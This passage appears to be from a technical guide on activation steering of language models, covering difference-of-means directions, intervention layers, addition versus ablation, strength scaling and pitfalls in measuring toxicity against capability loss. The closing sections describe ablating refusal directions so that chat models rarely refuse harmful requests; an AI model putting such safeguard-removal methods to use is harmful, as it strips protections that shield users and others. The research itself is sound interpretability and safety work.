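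No other direction has this guarantee. Take $d = (4, 0)$, a rival direction $u = (0.8, 0.6)$, and a model whose toxicity readout is $\beta = (1, -5)$, which is permissible because $\beta \cdot d = 4$. One unit of push against $d$ lowers the readout by 1, but one unit of push against $u$ raises it by 2.2, since $\beta \cdot u = 0.8 - 3 = -2.2$. The guarantee holds even if the labels are noisy or the model's concept is only related to the experimenter's. However, it covers only the sign of the effect, not its size, and it assumes that the model's readout is linear. With luck, a probe may still find a direction closer to $\beta$.

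*Representation Surgery* (Singh, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2024) derives the same vector in a second way. It finds the affine map (a matrix multiplication plus a constant shift) that gives toxic activations the same mean as harmless ones while moving them as little as possible in squared distance. That map is just a shift by $-d$, which suggests pushing activations by the full distance between the two means.

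Both estimators need one activation per passage. Most experimenters take it at the last token, when the model has processed the whole passage. But steering acts on every token the model generates, and the last token of a finished sentence is often just a full stop. Singh and colleagues fitted their maps on last tokens and applied them at every step, and they suspect that this mismatch weakened their detoxification. Averaging over all the tokens in the passage reduces the mismatch but includes words such as "the" and "next", which have little to do with toxicity. Cui and Chen briefly tried averaging on instruction-tuned models but stopped after unpromising results. Computing both versions takes almost no extra compute, so experimenters can try both and use the validation prompts to choose between them.

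### Choosing where to intervene

Researchers most often intervene on the residual stream after one layer. If they alter it at every token, all later layers read from the altered vectors, so nothing bypasses the intervention. Cui and Chen compared the residual stream with places inside a layer in instruction-tuned models, and found that the residual stream gave the strongest and most stable effects. The choice of layer also matters a great deal. *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function* reports that intervening at badly chosen layers either had no effect or made the model produce nonsense, and that layers near the middle of the network worked best.

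Later layers might rebuild a concept from whatever the intervention left behind, which is one reason to intervene at several layers. The effects of these interventions then add up. She and colleagues steered CrystalChat, a chat model, towards happiness after a user had insulted it. Steering the last seven layers hardly changed the model's puzzled reply, while steering eleven made the reply exuberant. When they steered fifteen layers more strongly, the model repeated "share" and "happy" over and over.

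Steering can also be narrowed to individual attention heads. In their main experiments on inference-time intervention, Li and colleagues steered 48 of LLaMA-7B's 1,024 heads. Many of their probes did no better than chance, while the best reached 83.3% accuracy. When the steering strength was tuned separately for each method, steering selected heads scored 42.3% and steering all heads scored 35.4%.

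DeStein instead steers every head and multiplies each push by the accuracy of that head's probe. This weighting made almost no difference, since without it toxicity was 0.207 instead of 0.203. A probe's accuracy runs only from about 50% to 100%, so the largest weight is at most about twice the smallest. Moving the intervention to the feed-forward blocks, the other main component of each layer, made far more difference. Toxicity doubled to 0.404, and perplexity rose from 39 to 148. (Perplexity measures how improbable another language model finds the text, so high values usually mean that it reads badly.)

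An accurate probe on a head does not show that the model keeps the concept there. Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, tested this on Alpaca-7B, an instruction-tuned version of LLaMA-7B. Steering truthfulness with mean-difference vectors worked much better at 16 heads chosen by probes than at 16 random heads. But when they trained the edit on pairs of true and false answers and restricted it to a given set of heads, random heads often did as well as the ones chosen by probes, and about as well as the same training applied without restriction. Of 24 single heads drawn at random, five were as effective, and none of those five had an accurate probe.

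A simple vector can fail where a better edit would succeed, so a failure may be due to the vector. But if training can make an edit work almost anywhere, a trained edit's success is weak evidence of how concepts are arranged in the base model. Applying the same simple recipe to every model is therefore a more informative way to compare base models, even though it understates how far each one could be steered. The recipe can use a different layer in each model. If every model gets the same search over layers on validation prompts, no model is at a disadvantage merely because its best layer is different.

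### Addition, ablation and affine steering

Once the direction and place are fixed, the experimenter has to decide how to change the activation. Inference-time intervention uses addition, with the strength in units of $\sigma$, the standard deviation of the activations along $r$. To steer away from toxicity, it becomes

$$h' = h - \alpha\sigma r.$$

Directional ablation removes the component along $r$, leaving $h - (h \cdot r)\,r$. The affine version also puts back the component of a reference activation $m$, usually the mean for harmless text:

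$$h' = h - (h \cdot r)\,r + (m \cdot r)\,r.$$

In a simple example, activations have three dimensions, harmless passages average $(1, 3, 2)$, and toxic ones average $(4, 7, 2)$. Then $d = (3, 4, 0)$, which has length 5, and $r = (0.6, 0.8, 0)$. The harmless mean has a component of 3 along $r$, and the toxic mean has a component of 8. If $\sigma$ is 3 and the strength $\alpha$ is 2, addition moves an activation 6 units along $r$. The table shows the result of applying each operation to the harmless mean and to an activation $h = (5, 5, 1)$, whose component along $r$ is 7.

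| Operation | $h$ becomes | Its component along $r$ | Harmless mean becomes | Its component along $r$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | (5, 5, 1) | 7 | (1, 3, 2) | 3 |
| Addition | (1.4, 0.2, 1) | 1 | (−2.6, −1.8, 2) | −3 |
| Ablation | (0.8, −0.6, 1) | 0 | (−0.8, 0.6, 2) | 0 |
| Affine | (2.6, 1.8, 1) | 3 | (1, 3, 2) | 3 |

Addition shifts every activation by the same amount, which makes sense only if harmless text can tolerate the same shift as toxic text. Ablation assumes that a component of zero means the concept is absent. *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function* disputes this, because typical activations are often far from the origin and text usually shows some degree of a behaviour. In the example, ablation moves even the average harmless activation by 3 units. The affine version leaves that activation unchanged, but it assumes that one reference value suits whatever the model is writing.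 A harmless mean taken from cooking blogs could be wrong for a courtroom drama.

Plain ablation also ignores correlations between toxicity and everything else in the activation. Gaintseva, Stepanov and colleagues (2026), in *MidSteer*, prove that it is the smallest affine change that removes every linear trace of a concept if the activations average zero, spread equally in all directions and have no correlations. More generally, the smallest such change comes from LEACE, a formula by Belrose and colleagues. For a single yes-or-no concept, with overall mean $\mu$ and an invertible covariance matrix $\Sigma$, it reduces to

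$$h' = h - \frac{(\Sigma^{-1} d) \cdot (h - \mu)}{d \cdot \Sigma^{-1} d}\; d.$$

The fraction estimates how toxic $h$ is after allowing for the correlations, and the formula removes that much along $d$. In the example, with equally many passages of each kind, $\mu$ is $(2.5, 5, 2)$ and its component along $r$ is 5.5. The component of $h$ is 7, which is 1.5 higher. Now suppose that, within each kind of passage, activations one unit lower on the third coordinate also tend to be one unit lower along $r$. The third coordinate of $h$ is one unit below average, so its component along $r$ understates its toxicity. LEACE therefore estimates the excess as 2.5 instead of 1.5, and moves $h$ to $(3.5, 3, 1)$.

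In preliminary trials for *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function*, LEACE did not improve control over refusal and often made it worse. Estimating $\Sigma$ is also demanding, because it has 1,600 rows and columns for GPT-2-XL.

### When ablation and addition should disagree

Addition and ablation have similar effects on toxic text if all toxic activations lie about equally far along $r$ and the push matches that distance. They can still differ on harmless text, because ablation hardly moves an activation whose component along $r$ is already near zero, while addition moves it by the full push. This difference is the likely reason if addition makes the model ramble and ablation doesn't.

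Ablation fails when the harmless mean along $r$ is too far from zero. Suppose harmless activations average −3 along $r$ and toxic ones average 2. Ablation sets both to 0, which moves harmless text closer to the toxic mean. Singh and colleagues raise a related objection to any method that only erases toxicity, which is that a model that can no longer distinguish toxic from harmless text might write toxic text more often. EleutherAI gives the smallest shift that erases a concept when every example's label is known. With equal numbers of toxic and harmless examples, it moves toxic activations by $-d/2$ and harmless ones by $+d/2$. Both means end up at the midpoint, which doesn't help someone who wants all the text to be harmless. For that goal, addition should work better than ablation, and so should an affine version of ablation that uses the harmless mean as its reference.

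Addition also leaves later layers more information about toxicity than ablation does. It shifts all activations equally, so a probe at that layer would separate toxic from harmless text as well as before once its threshold is adjusted. Ablation along the difference of means gives both groups the same mean, so no linear classifier can then separate them better than chance. Addition is therefore the better fit if a developer wants a model that recognises toxic text but doesn't write it, for instance to moderate comments. If a model still performs well after addition but not after ablation, it may be using its concept of toxicity for something useful.

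Singh and colleagues reduced the damage to harmless text by shifting an activation only if it lay closer to the toxic mean than to the harmless one. GPT-2-large's worst-of-25 toxicity score fell from 0.39 to 0.33, while its perplexity rose from 24.7 to 28.0. When they also matched the spread of the toxic activations to that of the harmless ones, toxicity fell to 0.29 and perplexity rose to 30.7. But a conditional shift makes the test harder to interpret, because the shift's success depends on both the direction and the classifier that triggers it.

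### Why equal strength is not an equal push

The strength $\alpha$ means different things in different methods. For inference-time intervention, Li and colleagues settled on a strength of 15, which means 15 standard deviations in each of 48 heads. DeStein multiplies the unscaled difference of means, so its strength of 0.38 for GPT-2-large is 38% of the distance between the two groups' means, in every head, before the probe weighting. Other experimenters multiply a unit vector, so their strengths are in the raw units of the activations.

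Raw units are the worst choice for comparing models. If the standard deviation $\sigma$ is 3 in one base model and 0.5 in another, a push of 3 units is one standard deviation in the first and six in the second. The second model may start to ramble only because the experimenter pushed it harder. She and colleagues needed a coefficient of about 10 for the clearest effects in the Crystal models and about 3 in Amber, although both families have about 7 billion parameters and activations with 4,096 dimensions. They mention differences in internal scale as a possible cause but did not investigate it.

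Including $\sigma$ in the formula corrects for scale but introduces a subtler bias. Li and colleagues compute $\sigma$ over true and false answers together, so it reflects the gap between the groups as well as the spread within them. For toxicity, call the gap $g$ and the spread within each group $s$, and assume equally many examples of each kind. Then $\sigma^2 = s^2 + g^2/4$. Since the discriminability index $d'$ equals $g/s$, the push measured in gaps is

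$$\frac{\alpha\sigma}{g} = \alpha\sqrt{\frac{1}{d'^2} + \frac{1}{4}}.$$

At a strength of 2, a model with a $d'$ of 4 gets a push of about 1.1 gaps, roughly enough to move the average toxic activation to the harmless mean. A model with a $d'$ of 0.5 gets a push of about 4.1 gaps, which moves the average toxic activation far past that mean. Measuring strength in gaps would instead make the push larger in the first model relative to within-group spread, since one gap is four within-group standard deviations there and only half of one in the second. Because no single unit makes the push equal in every respect, it is safer to try a range of strengths in each model and compare the models at strengths that reduce their capability by the same amount.

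### DeStein and LM-Steer on base models

DeStein tests one recipe on several base models. Li and colleagues used a steering strength of 0.38 for GPT-2-large and 0.3 for all the larger models, with an equal mix of toxic and non-toxic openings.

| Base model | Worst-of-25 toxicity, before and after | Perplexity, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2-large | 0.557, 0.203 | 27.3, 37.8 |
| GPT-2-XL | 0.560, 0.322 | 18.1, 25.0 |
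| Llama-2-7B | 0.539, 0.296 | 17.7, 29.2 |
| MPT-7B | 0.506, 0.291 | 14.0, 17.7 |
| OPT-6.7B | 0.622, 0.437 | 16.1, 33.3 |
| Llama-2-13B | 0.543, 0.353 | 17.0, 20.3 |

OPT-6.7B and MPT-7B are similar in size but responded very differently to steering. Toxicity fell by 0.185 in OPT while perplexity doubled, whereas in MPT it fell by 0.215 and perplexity rose by about a quarter. The intervention may well have been stronger in OPT, but weakening it enough to match MPT's rise in perplexity would presumably make OPT's fall in toxicity even smaller. Turner and colleagues also found that detoxifying OPT with a very different vector raised perplexity substantially, so a badly estimated direction is a less likely explanation. These two results suggest that toxicity is less separable in OPT than in MPT, though perplexity was measured with a different model for each family. OPT and MPT differ in too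 many ways to say why toxicity would be less separable in OPT.

The team also tested Llama-2-13B on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, and its accuracy fell from 55.7% to 53.0%. This loss is easy to miss if you look only at perplexity, which rose less in this model than in any of the others.

LM-Steer, an earlier method, works at the very end of the network. A language model scores each possible next token by taking the dot product of its final vector $c$ with a stored vector $e_v$ for that token. Han, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Word Embeddings Are Steers for Language Models*, replaced each $e_v$ with $e_v + \epsilon W e_v$, where $W$ is a square matrix and $\epsilon$ sets the strength. They trained $W$ on labelled comments so that a positive $\epsilon$ made the harmless comments more likely and a negative one made the toxic comments more likely. The new score can also be written as

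$$c \cdot (e_v + \epsilon W e_v) = (c + \epsilon W^{\top} c) \cdot e_v,$$

so LM-Steer is equivalent to changing the final activation by an amount that depends on the activation itself.

With non-toxic openings, LM-Steer gave GPT-2-large a worst-of-25 score of 0.249, compared with 0.527 for the smallest GPT-2 without steering. It also worked on GPT-J and on base models from the Pythia and Llama-2 families. It is a weak test of separability because $W$ has about 1.6 million trained entries in GPT-2-large, so its success may come more from the labelled comments than from anything the base model learned in pretraining.

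As a baseline, Han and colleagues also trained a soft blacklist, which raises or lowers each token's score by an amount fixed for that token, whatever the context. It reached 0.270, nearly as low as LM-Steer. Adding a constant vector $v$ to the final activation does much the same thing, because it changes the score of each token $t$ by $v \cdot e_t$, where $e_t$ is the token's output embedding, regardless of what came before. Steering only the last layer may therefore test little more than the effect of penalizing certain words. Singh and colleagues intervened there too, so their detoxification results are open to the same doubt. Intervening in the middle of the network is a better test of how the model represents toxicity, because the later layers still process the altered activation.

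### When steerability appears during pretraining

The result also depends on how long the model has been pretrained. She and colleagues saved checkpoints of Crystal, an open 7-billion-parameter model, every 15,000 steps. They lightly instruction-tuned each one on dialogues so it would respond to prompts. For each of six emotions, they recorded activations at the end of short scenarios, such as someone cutting in line, and found the direction along which the differences between contrasting scenarios varied most. They then shifted the model's activations along that direction and had ChatGPT rate how strongly the output expressed the emotion.

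Steering the model towards anger had no notable effect until about 68% of the way through pretraining, after which the effect rose sharply. The model could express anger in response to a suitable prompt well before that. She and colleagues also steered the model towards correct answers on four sets of multiple-choice questions. This lowered accuracy early in pretraining and raised it only later.

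| Concept | When steering began to work in Crystal |
|---|---|
| Anger | About 68% of pretraining |
| Fear | Relatively early, like anger |
| Sadness, surprise, disgust | Later, with inconclusive effects even at the end |
| Correct answers to questions about facts (OBQA) | 65% |
| Correct answers about a passage (RACE) | 90% |
| Correct answers to easier reasoning questions (ARC Easy) | 98% |
| Correct answers to harder reasoning questions (ARC Challenge) | 99% |

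The dates are approximate. The experiment used the same steering coefficient for every checkpoint, so if the scale of the activations changed during pretraining, the relative strength of the steering changed too, which could account for some of the apparent emergence. Early checkpoints may also have learned less from the instruction-tuning dialogues, and their weak response to steering might reflect that instead of how they represent anger. By one measure, though, the tuning changed the models little, raising the final checkpoint's accuracy on ARC Challenge only from 47.3% to 49.4%.

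The table does not include toxicity, so it doesn't show when toxicity becomes steerable. But the concepts it does include became steerable at different points in training, so small, short runs could mislead a developer who uses them to choose data for a large one. If toxicity becomes steerable late, a mixture of text could fail the test in the short run and pass it in the long one. The share of pretraining completed may also be the wrong thing to track. For factual relations, Merullo and colleagues found that linear structure depended on how many examples the model had seen, at both early and late checkpoints. Steering several checkpoints of each small run would show whether the effect had levelled off or was still growing when training stopped.

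## Measuring the fall in harm against the loss of capability

After steering a base model at several strengths, the tester has thousands of continuations and needs two numbers for each strength, one for harm and one for loss of capability. Different researchers measure these in different ways, which makes published results hard to compare. Some common measures also miss the kind of damage that steering tends to cause.

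### Scoring harm

The harm score depends on which prompts testers choose and how many continuations they generate. RealToxicityPrompts, a dataset from 2020, contains about 100,000 sentence openings from web pages, and testers usually pick a subset. Singh and colleagues computed their worst-of-25 scores from 10,000 non-toxic openings. In *Breaking Bad Tokens* (2025), Goyal, Rathi and colleagues used 1,199 especially challenging openings and had the model write one continuation of each, always choosing the most probable token. Scoring the worst of 25 continuations detects much rarer behaviour. If a model has a 1% chance of writing something toxic after a given opening, at least one of 25 continuations will be toxic 22% of the time, but a single continuation will nearly always be non-toxic.

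ToxiGen, a 2022 dataset, consists of machine-written statements about minority groups, most of them without slurs or swear words. Testers can use these statements as prompts to see whether the model continues a prejudiced line of thought in polite language.

For most of the past decade, researchers scored the continuations with Perspective API. Jigsaw, the Google subsidiary that developed it, defines a toxic comment as a rude, disrespectful or unreasonable one that is likely to make people leave a discussion. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API*, found 61 papers that used it to evaluate language models. Its score runs from 0 to 1 and reflects the classifier's confidence that a text is toxic, assuming that half of all text is. A fall from 0.6 to 0.3 therefore doesn't mean the text is half as harmful.

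Perspective also scores each text without its context. Hartmann and colleagues cite studies in which it missed implicit hate speech and labelled replies to hate speech as hateful. An early version gave "I am a gay man" a high toxicity score. A continuation that calls the new neighbours "exactly what you'd expect from those people" could easily get a lower score than a friendly one with a swear word in it.

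Jigsaw retrained the classifier several times without publishing version numbers. Hartmann and colleagues describe how Pozzobon and colleagues (2023) rescored RealToxicityPrompts with a later version. About 10,000 prompts changed from toxic to non-toxic and 232 changed the other way, so the number of toxic prompts fell by 49%. The new scores also changed the ranking of 37 language models on a standard toxicity benchmark. A tester who scored steered text in 2023 and copied the unsteered baseline from a 2021 paper could have found a large fall in toxicity even if steering had no effect.

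Perspective will shut down after December 31, 2026, according to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*. Jigsaw stopped taking requests for access in February and offers no direct help with moving to another tool. Hartmann and colleagues have published Perspective scores for 5.9 million existing texts, which will let researchers study how the classifier behaved. But researchers won't be able to score new continuations with it, so comparing a new model with DeStein's results will require generating text from the older models again and scoring everything with another tool.

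Detoxify, the open-source classifier that Goyal and colleagues used, avoids silent updates because a tester can keep one version and run it locally. But it was trained on comments that Jigsaw released for public competitions, so it probably shares some of Perspective's blind spots. Testers often take their contrast data from the same competitions, as Singh and colleagues did. The steering direction and the classifier then come from similar labels, and steering may work best on the features that the classifier detects. A second scorer trained on labels from elsewhere would show whether the fall in harm extends beyond those features.

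The main alternative is to give another language model a written definition of harm and have it judge each continuation. A model judge can take the opening into account and recognise an insult without swear words. Its reliability varies with the task. For *When is Your LLM Steerable?* (Fan, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), three people checked 600 steered responses that a small OpenAI model had labelled as successes or failures. Agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.83, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. In *Steerable by Design* (Castillo, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a judge rated how strongly a concept was present on a scale from 0 to 2, and it matched a person's rating only 60% of the time. Two people matched each other 54% of the time, so part of the disagreement comes from the task itself. A tester should have people rate a few hundred continuations, both steered and unsteered, because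 a judge that works well on ordinary text may do worse on the strange text that steering produces.

### Measuring what steering costs

Cross-entropy loss measures how well the steered model predicts text that people wrote. For a text of $N$ tokens $x_1, \dots, x_N$, it is

$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N} \log p(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1}),$$

and perplexity is $e^L$. On WikiText-2, a set of Wikipedia articles, Singh and colleagues measured a perplexity of 22.6 for GPT-2-large without steering and 54.0 under their strongest intervention. The steered model gave the correct next word, on (geometric) average, only 42% of the probability it had given before.

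The perplexity figures for DeStein came instead from a second model that scored the steered model's own text. Low values on this measure can be misleading, because a model that repeats one phrase produces very predictable text. Counting distinct word sequences helps catch such repetition. The two kinds of perplexity can also differ greatly. The intervention that more than doubled perplexity on WikiText-2 raised the perplexity of GPT-2-large's own continuations only from 24.7 to 36.4.

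Task benchmarks such as ARC and HellaSwag test knowledge and reasoning, mostly with multiple-choice questions. A tester usually scores a base model by comparing the probabilities it gives to the listed answers, so the model never writes anything. If steering lowers the right answer's score by 3 and the closest wrong answer's score by 2.9, the model still chooses correctly unless the two were almost tied. When the model writes freely, it chooses among tens of thousands of tokens at every step, and each bad choice becomes part of the text it continues. If steering gives each token a 5% chance of being nonsense, only 36% of 20-token continuations will contain no nonsense.

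Goyal and colleagues steered GPT-2 Small, a base model with about 124 million parameters. They used directions from a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks activations down into many features, each with its own direction. At their highest steering strength, accuracy on seven benchmarks hardly changed, and the largest drop was about 6%, on a set of yes-or-no questions. But at strengths of 1.5 and above, almost everything the model wrote was incoherent. They conclude that the model kept its knowledge but had trouble choosing replacement words. That may be right, but a developer who checked only the benchmarks would have missed the incoherence.

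The tester therefore also needs a measure of fluency in free text. A model can judge fluency, but its absolute ratings are hard to interpret. In Castillo and colleagues' study, the model judge gave the middle mark to 73 of the 88 replies that people had given the top mark for fluency. Since a score of 1 out of 2 may describe perfectly readable text, the tester should use the same judge throughout and compare the steered model's score with its unsteered score.

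### Why harm stops falling before the damage does

*Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau, 2026) gives a simple theory of what happens as the strength rises. It assumes a toy model that has learned its training data perfectly and turns an activation directly into next-token scores. Steering by $\alpha$ times a difference of means then changes the probability of each token $z$ from $p_0(z)$ to

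$$p_\alpha(z) = \frac{p_0(z)\, e^{\alpha M(z)}}{\sum_{z'} p_0(z')\, e^{\alpha M(z')}}.$$

For steering from toxic towards harmless text, $M(z)$ is the average log-probability of the token after the harmless contexts minus its average after the toxic ones.

Suppose only three words can follow "The family who moved in next door are". The word "lovely" has an $M$ of 2, "from" has an $M$ of 1, and a slur has an $M$ of −2.

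| Strength | "lovely" | "from" | Slur |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 70% | 20% |
| 1 | 28% | 71% | 1% |
| 3 | 74% | 26% | under 0.01% |
| 6 | 98% | 2% | under 0.01% |

The slur has almost disappeared at strength 1. Increasing the strength further barely reduces harm, but it makes the model write "lovely" even where the word doesn't fit. The probability of "from" rises slightly and then collapses. Taimeskhanov and colleagues prove that most tokens follow this pattern in their toy model, and they report similar behaviour in eleven real language models. A token's probability grows only while its $M$ is above the average for the current distribution, and that average rises with the strength. At very high strengths, the tokens with the largest $M$ get most of the probability, which may be why strongly steered models often repeat a few words.

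The theory suggests that if a concept is separable, a range of steering strengths will remove most of the harm while the text still reads well. It also suggests that no single strength suits every opening, because the peaks depend on the context.

### Comparing models at the same cost

The tester plots one point for each steering strength, with loss of capability on the horizontal axis and harm on the vertical axis. The unsteered model sits at zero loss. The tester then draws a vertical line at the largest acceptable loss, and the lowest point on or to the left of the line shows the least harm achieved within that limit. To compare base models, the tester applies the same limit to each and measures each model's loss from its own unsteered performance. Models often start with different levels of harm, so the tester should report both the fall in harm and the level that remains. A model that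 starts with little toxicity can show a smaller fall than another model and still be less toxic after steering.

Singh and colleagues' results for GPT-2-large include a small comparison of this kind, though between methods. They tried shifting only the activations near the toxic mean, with and without matching the spread, and they also tried changing every activation.

| Intervention | Worst-of-25 toxicity | Perplexity on WikiText-2 | Perplexity of generated text |
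|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.39 | 22.6 | 24.7 |
| Mean, selected activations | 0.33 | 22.7 | 28.0 |
| Mean and spread, selected activations | 0.29 | 24.2 | 30.7 |
| Mean, all activations | 0.28 | 23.7 | 32.4 |
| Mean and spread, all activations | 0.17 | 54.0 | 36.4 |

The last row has by far the lowest toxicity. But if perplexity on WikiText-2 may rise by no more than 10%, that row far exceeds the limit, and the best option is the plain shift of all activations, which lowers toxicity to 0.28. If the limit is instead a perplexity of 31 on the generated text, the plain shift exceeds it, and matching the mean and spread of selected activations is best. Selective steering may appear to do little harm to WikiText-2 perplexity partly because encyclopaedia articles rarely trigger it. The tester should therefore choose the measures of capability loss before seeing the results, and include at least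 one for ordinary text and one for the model's own writing.

Comparing two models at the same loss of capability can even reverse their ranking. Castillo and colleagues used a difference of means to steer several models towards 100 concepts. The models included Pythia-2.8B-SFT, a Pythia base model that they had finetuned to follow instructions, and Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, which has had far more training. A judge scored the presence of the concept from 0 to 2. The judge also scored fluency and instruction-following, which Castillo and colleagues combined into one quality score with the same range.

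| Strength | Pythia: concept, quality | Qwen: concept, quality |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.28, 1.44 | 0.29, 1.77 |
| 0.2 | 0.50, 1.01 | 0.31, 1.78 |
| 0.4 | 0.82, 0.25 | 0.33, 1.77 |
| 1 | 0.96, 0.09 | 0.61, 1.47 |
| 1.5 | 1.02, 0.06 | 0.94, 0.92 |

Qwen is easier to steer than Pythia at a moderate loss of quality. At a strength of 1, Qwen gained 0.32 on the concept and lost 0.30 in quality, while Pythia, at a strength of 0.2, gained 0.22 and lost 0.43. Comparing the models at the same strength can reverse this ranking. At 0.4, Pythia has a concept score of 0.82 and Qwen only 0.33, but Pythia has lost most of its quality and Qwen has lost none. Both models had been finetuned, and the experiment steered towards concepts instead of away from harm, so these results are only weak evidence about toxicity in base models. The same reversal could happen there whenever models differ in how strongly they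 react to the same steering strength.

### False passes

*Incoherent text can score as harmless.* Goyal and colleagues steered GPT-2 Small with one direction at layer 5 and brought its Detoxify score close to zero at strengths of 2 and 2.5. Nearly all the text was incoherent at strengths in this range, and a toxicity classifier is unlikely to flag incoherent text as toxic. Gemma-2-2B, a larger base model from Google, fell to 0.11 at a strength of 2.5 and mostly stayed as fluent as before. A tester who looked only at toxicity would have ranked GPT-2 Small's result higher.

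The simplest control is to give credit only for continuations that are both harmless and coherent. Wang, Miehling and colleagues (2026), in *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models*, build this into their score. When they try to suppress a behaviour, they compute

$$S = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} (1 - m_i)\, q_i,$$

where $m_i$ is 1 if response $i$ shows the behaviour and $q_i$ is 1 if the response is coherent. If steering makes 99% of continuations harmless but leaves only 5% coherent, $S$ cannot exceed 0.05. The same score for the unsteered model provides the baseline.

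A direction may represent rude vocabulary instead of hostility, so steering against it can remove swear words while the meaning stays. Goyal and colleagues looked for toxic features by running a list of profane, vulgar and derogatory terms through the model, which could easily favour features that represent vocabulary. When they steered the chat version of Gemma-2-2B and asked it about slurs, its answers kept their content, but some of the offensive words came out censored or altered. They wanted this result, since the model was supposed to keep its knowledge of toxic language. In a test of harm, the same effect would let a model pass even if it accused the neighbours of being criminals, as long as it didn't swear.

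The tester would see a large fall on RealToxicityPrompts and a small one on ToxiGen. They can confirm the problem by using a judge that looks for hostile claims, or by comparing steering with a method that only penalises particular words, such as Han and colleagues' soft blacklist.

In Castillo and colleagues' sweep, Pythia-2.8B-SFT reached its highest concept score, 1.11, at a steering strength of 6, where its fluency was 0.03 out of 2. The judge was giving marks for words loosely related to the concept, even though the text was incoherent. Testers sometimes steer towards toxicity as well as away from it, to check that the direction works both ways. If they scored the results like this, a stream of disconnected slurs would count as strong evidence that it does.

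The same weakness can make steering away from toxicity look more effective than it is. If a classifier gives higher toxicity scores to any text that mentions a minority group, steering can lower the score by making the model mention such groups less. The model's text might still be hostile towards the neighbours but no longer say that they come from Morocco. The tester can detect this by counting mentions of groups before and after steering, and by checking whether the model still completes friendly openings about those groups sensibly.

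Any large enough push disturbs the model, and the disturbance alone may lower toxicity, for instance by making the text vaguer. To measure this effect, the tester applies pushes in random directions, at the same layer and with the same length as the push along the toxicity direction. In a space of 1,600 dimensions, a random direction typically has an absolute cosine of about 0.025 or less with the toxicity direction, so a random push hardly moves the activation along it. If random pushes lower the harm score as much as the toxicity push does, the fall probably has little to do with toxicity.

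*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) uses random directions and directions built from randomly chosen features as controls. Many detoxification papers report no such control. Matching the length of the random vector to that of the steering vector may still make the comparison too easy, because a random vector can do less damage than a steering vector of the same length. A stricter control scales up the random vector until it reduces capability as much as the steering vector does.

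*One direction that affects several mechanisms.* In three chat models, Joad and colleagues computed a separate refusal direction for each of 11 groups of prompts, including hate speech, requests beyond the model's abilities and questions with missing information. In Gemma-2-9B-IT, cosines between these directions were typically 0.4 to 0.6, and some pairs were almost at right angles. Yet steering towards refusal had nearly the same effect with every direction, making the models refuse more harmful requests and also more harmless ones. This isn't very surprising, because when the cosine is around 0.5, a push along one direction also moves the activation about half as far along the other.

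Ablation revealed differences that steering had hidden. Without the safety direction, the models rarely refused harmful requests, but they still declined roughly 30% to 50% of requests in the groups unrelated to safety. Toxicity could behave similarly. A direction estimated from insults might lower the overall toxicity score while leaving threats intact, particularly if the prompts mostly provoke insults. From that score alone, the tester would conclude that the model has one separable concept of toxicity. Scoring insults, threats and attacks on groups separately would test this conclusion, especially if the tester estimates a direction from each kind and ablates it in turn.

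### False failures

Steering at the wrong layer or sweeping too coarsely can make a separable concept look entangled. At a badly chosen layer, harm hardly changes at any strength until the text breaks down. Searching all layers on validation prompts usually shows whether the choice of layer was the problem. It also helps to steer an easier concept, such as sentiment, with the same code. If sentiment doesn't respond at any layer either, the fault is probably in the procedure.

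The useful strengths can also fall between the ones the tester tries. Fan and colleagues steered three small chat models towards 150 concepts and labelled 1.4 million responses as too weakly steered, successful or too strongly steered. Success rose and then fell as the strength increased, but the range of strengths that worked was wide for some concepts and very narrow for others. On two of the models, directions from a probe needed strengths about 20 times as large as directions from a difference of means did. In Castillo and colleagues' sweep, a tester who started at a strength of 1 would have found only broken text from Pythia and missed the usable setting at 0.2. When the results jump from no effect to broken text, the tester should try more strengths in between before concluding anything.

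*Poor contrast data.* With too few examples, or examples that differ in irrelevant ways, the estimated direction points largely at something else. The tester sees a weak effect and high costs. A useful check for too few examples is to split the contrast data in half, estimate the direction from each half and compute the cosine between the two. If the gap between the true means has length $g$, the variances within each group add up to $T$ over all dimensions, and each half contains $n$ examples of each kind, the cosine should be roughly

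$$\frac{g^2}{g^2 + 2T/n}.$$

If the gap is 5 and there are 1,600 dimensions with a variance of 1 each, $T$ is 1,600. With 32 examples of each kind, the expected cosine between the halves is 0.2, and each estimate has a cosine of only about 0.45 with the true direction. With 500 examples, the expected cosine between the halves is 0.8. Joad and colleagues computed their directions from 32 prompts of each kind and, where they had enough data, drew further sets from the same category to check that the directions were stable. Without such a check, much of the apparent difference between two categories could be noise.

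This check cannot detect a bias that both halves share, such as toxic examples that are all about immigration. The tester needs a second set of contrast data from another source to detect that kind of bias.

*A concept that needs several dimensions.* Removing one direction may leave part of a concept behind. Harm then falls somewhat and levels off while the text is still fluent. To find out whether more directions would help, Wang and colleagues extract 1, 2, 3 or 5 directions from the same contrast data and ablate or add them together. If the directions are at right angles and have length one, ablating $k$ of them gives

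$$h' = h - \sum_{i=1}^{k} (h \cdot r_i)\, r_i.$$

They call a behaviour $t$-dimensionally steerable if control improves as the number of directions rises to $t$ and then levels off, both when adding the behaviour and when removing it.

They found that how well refusal could be controlled depended on what triggered it. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a single direction was enough to control refusals of harmful requests. But when they told the models to refuse everything, including harmless questions such as how fission differs from fusion, even five directions could not reliably control the refusals. Ablation had little effect in Llama, while in Qwen it changed the behaviour but also made many of the responses incoherent.

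General refusal may not need more than five dimensions. Wang and colleagues estimated the safety directions from harmful and harmless requests, but the general ones from the last token of finished answers. Directions estimated there may reflect how a refusal ends but have little influence on whether the model starts one. Better examples can sometimes make extra dimensions unnecessary. Joad and colleagues found that a single direction estimated from a mixture of all 11 groups of prompts suppressed refusal broadly, including the kinds that had survived ablation of the safety direction.

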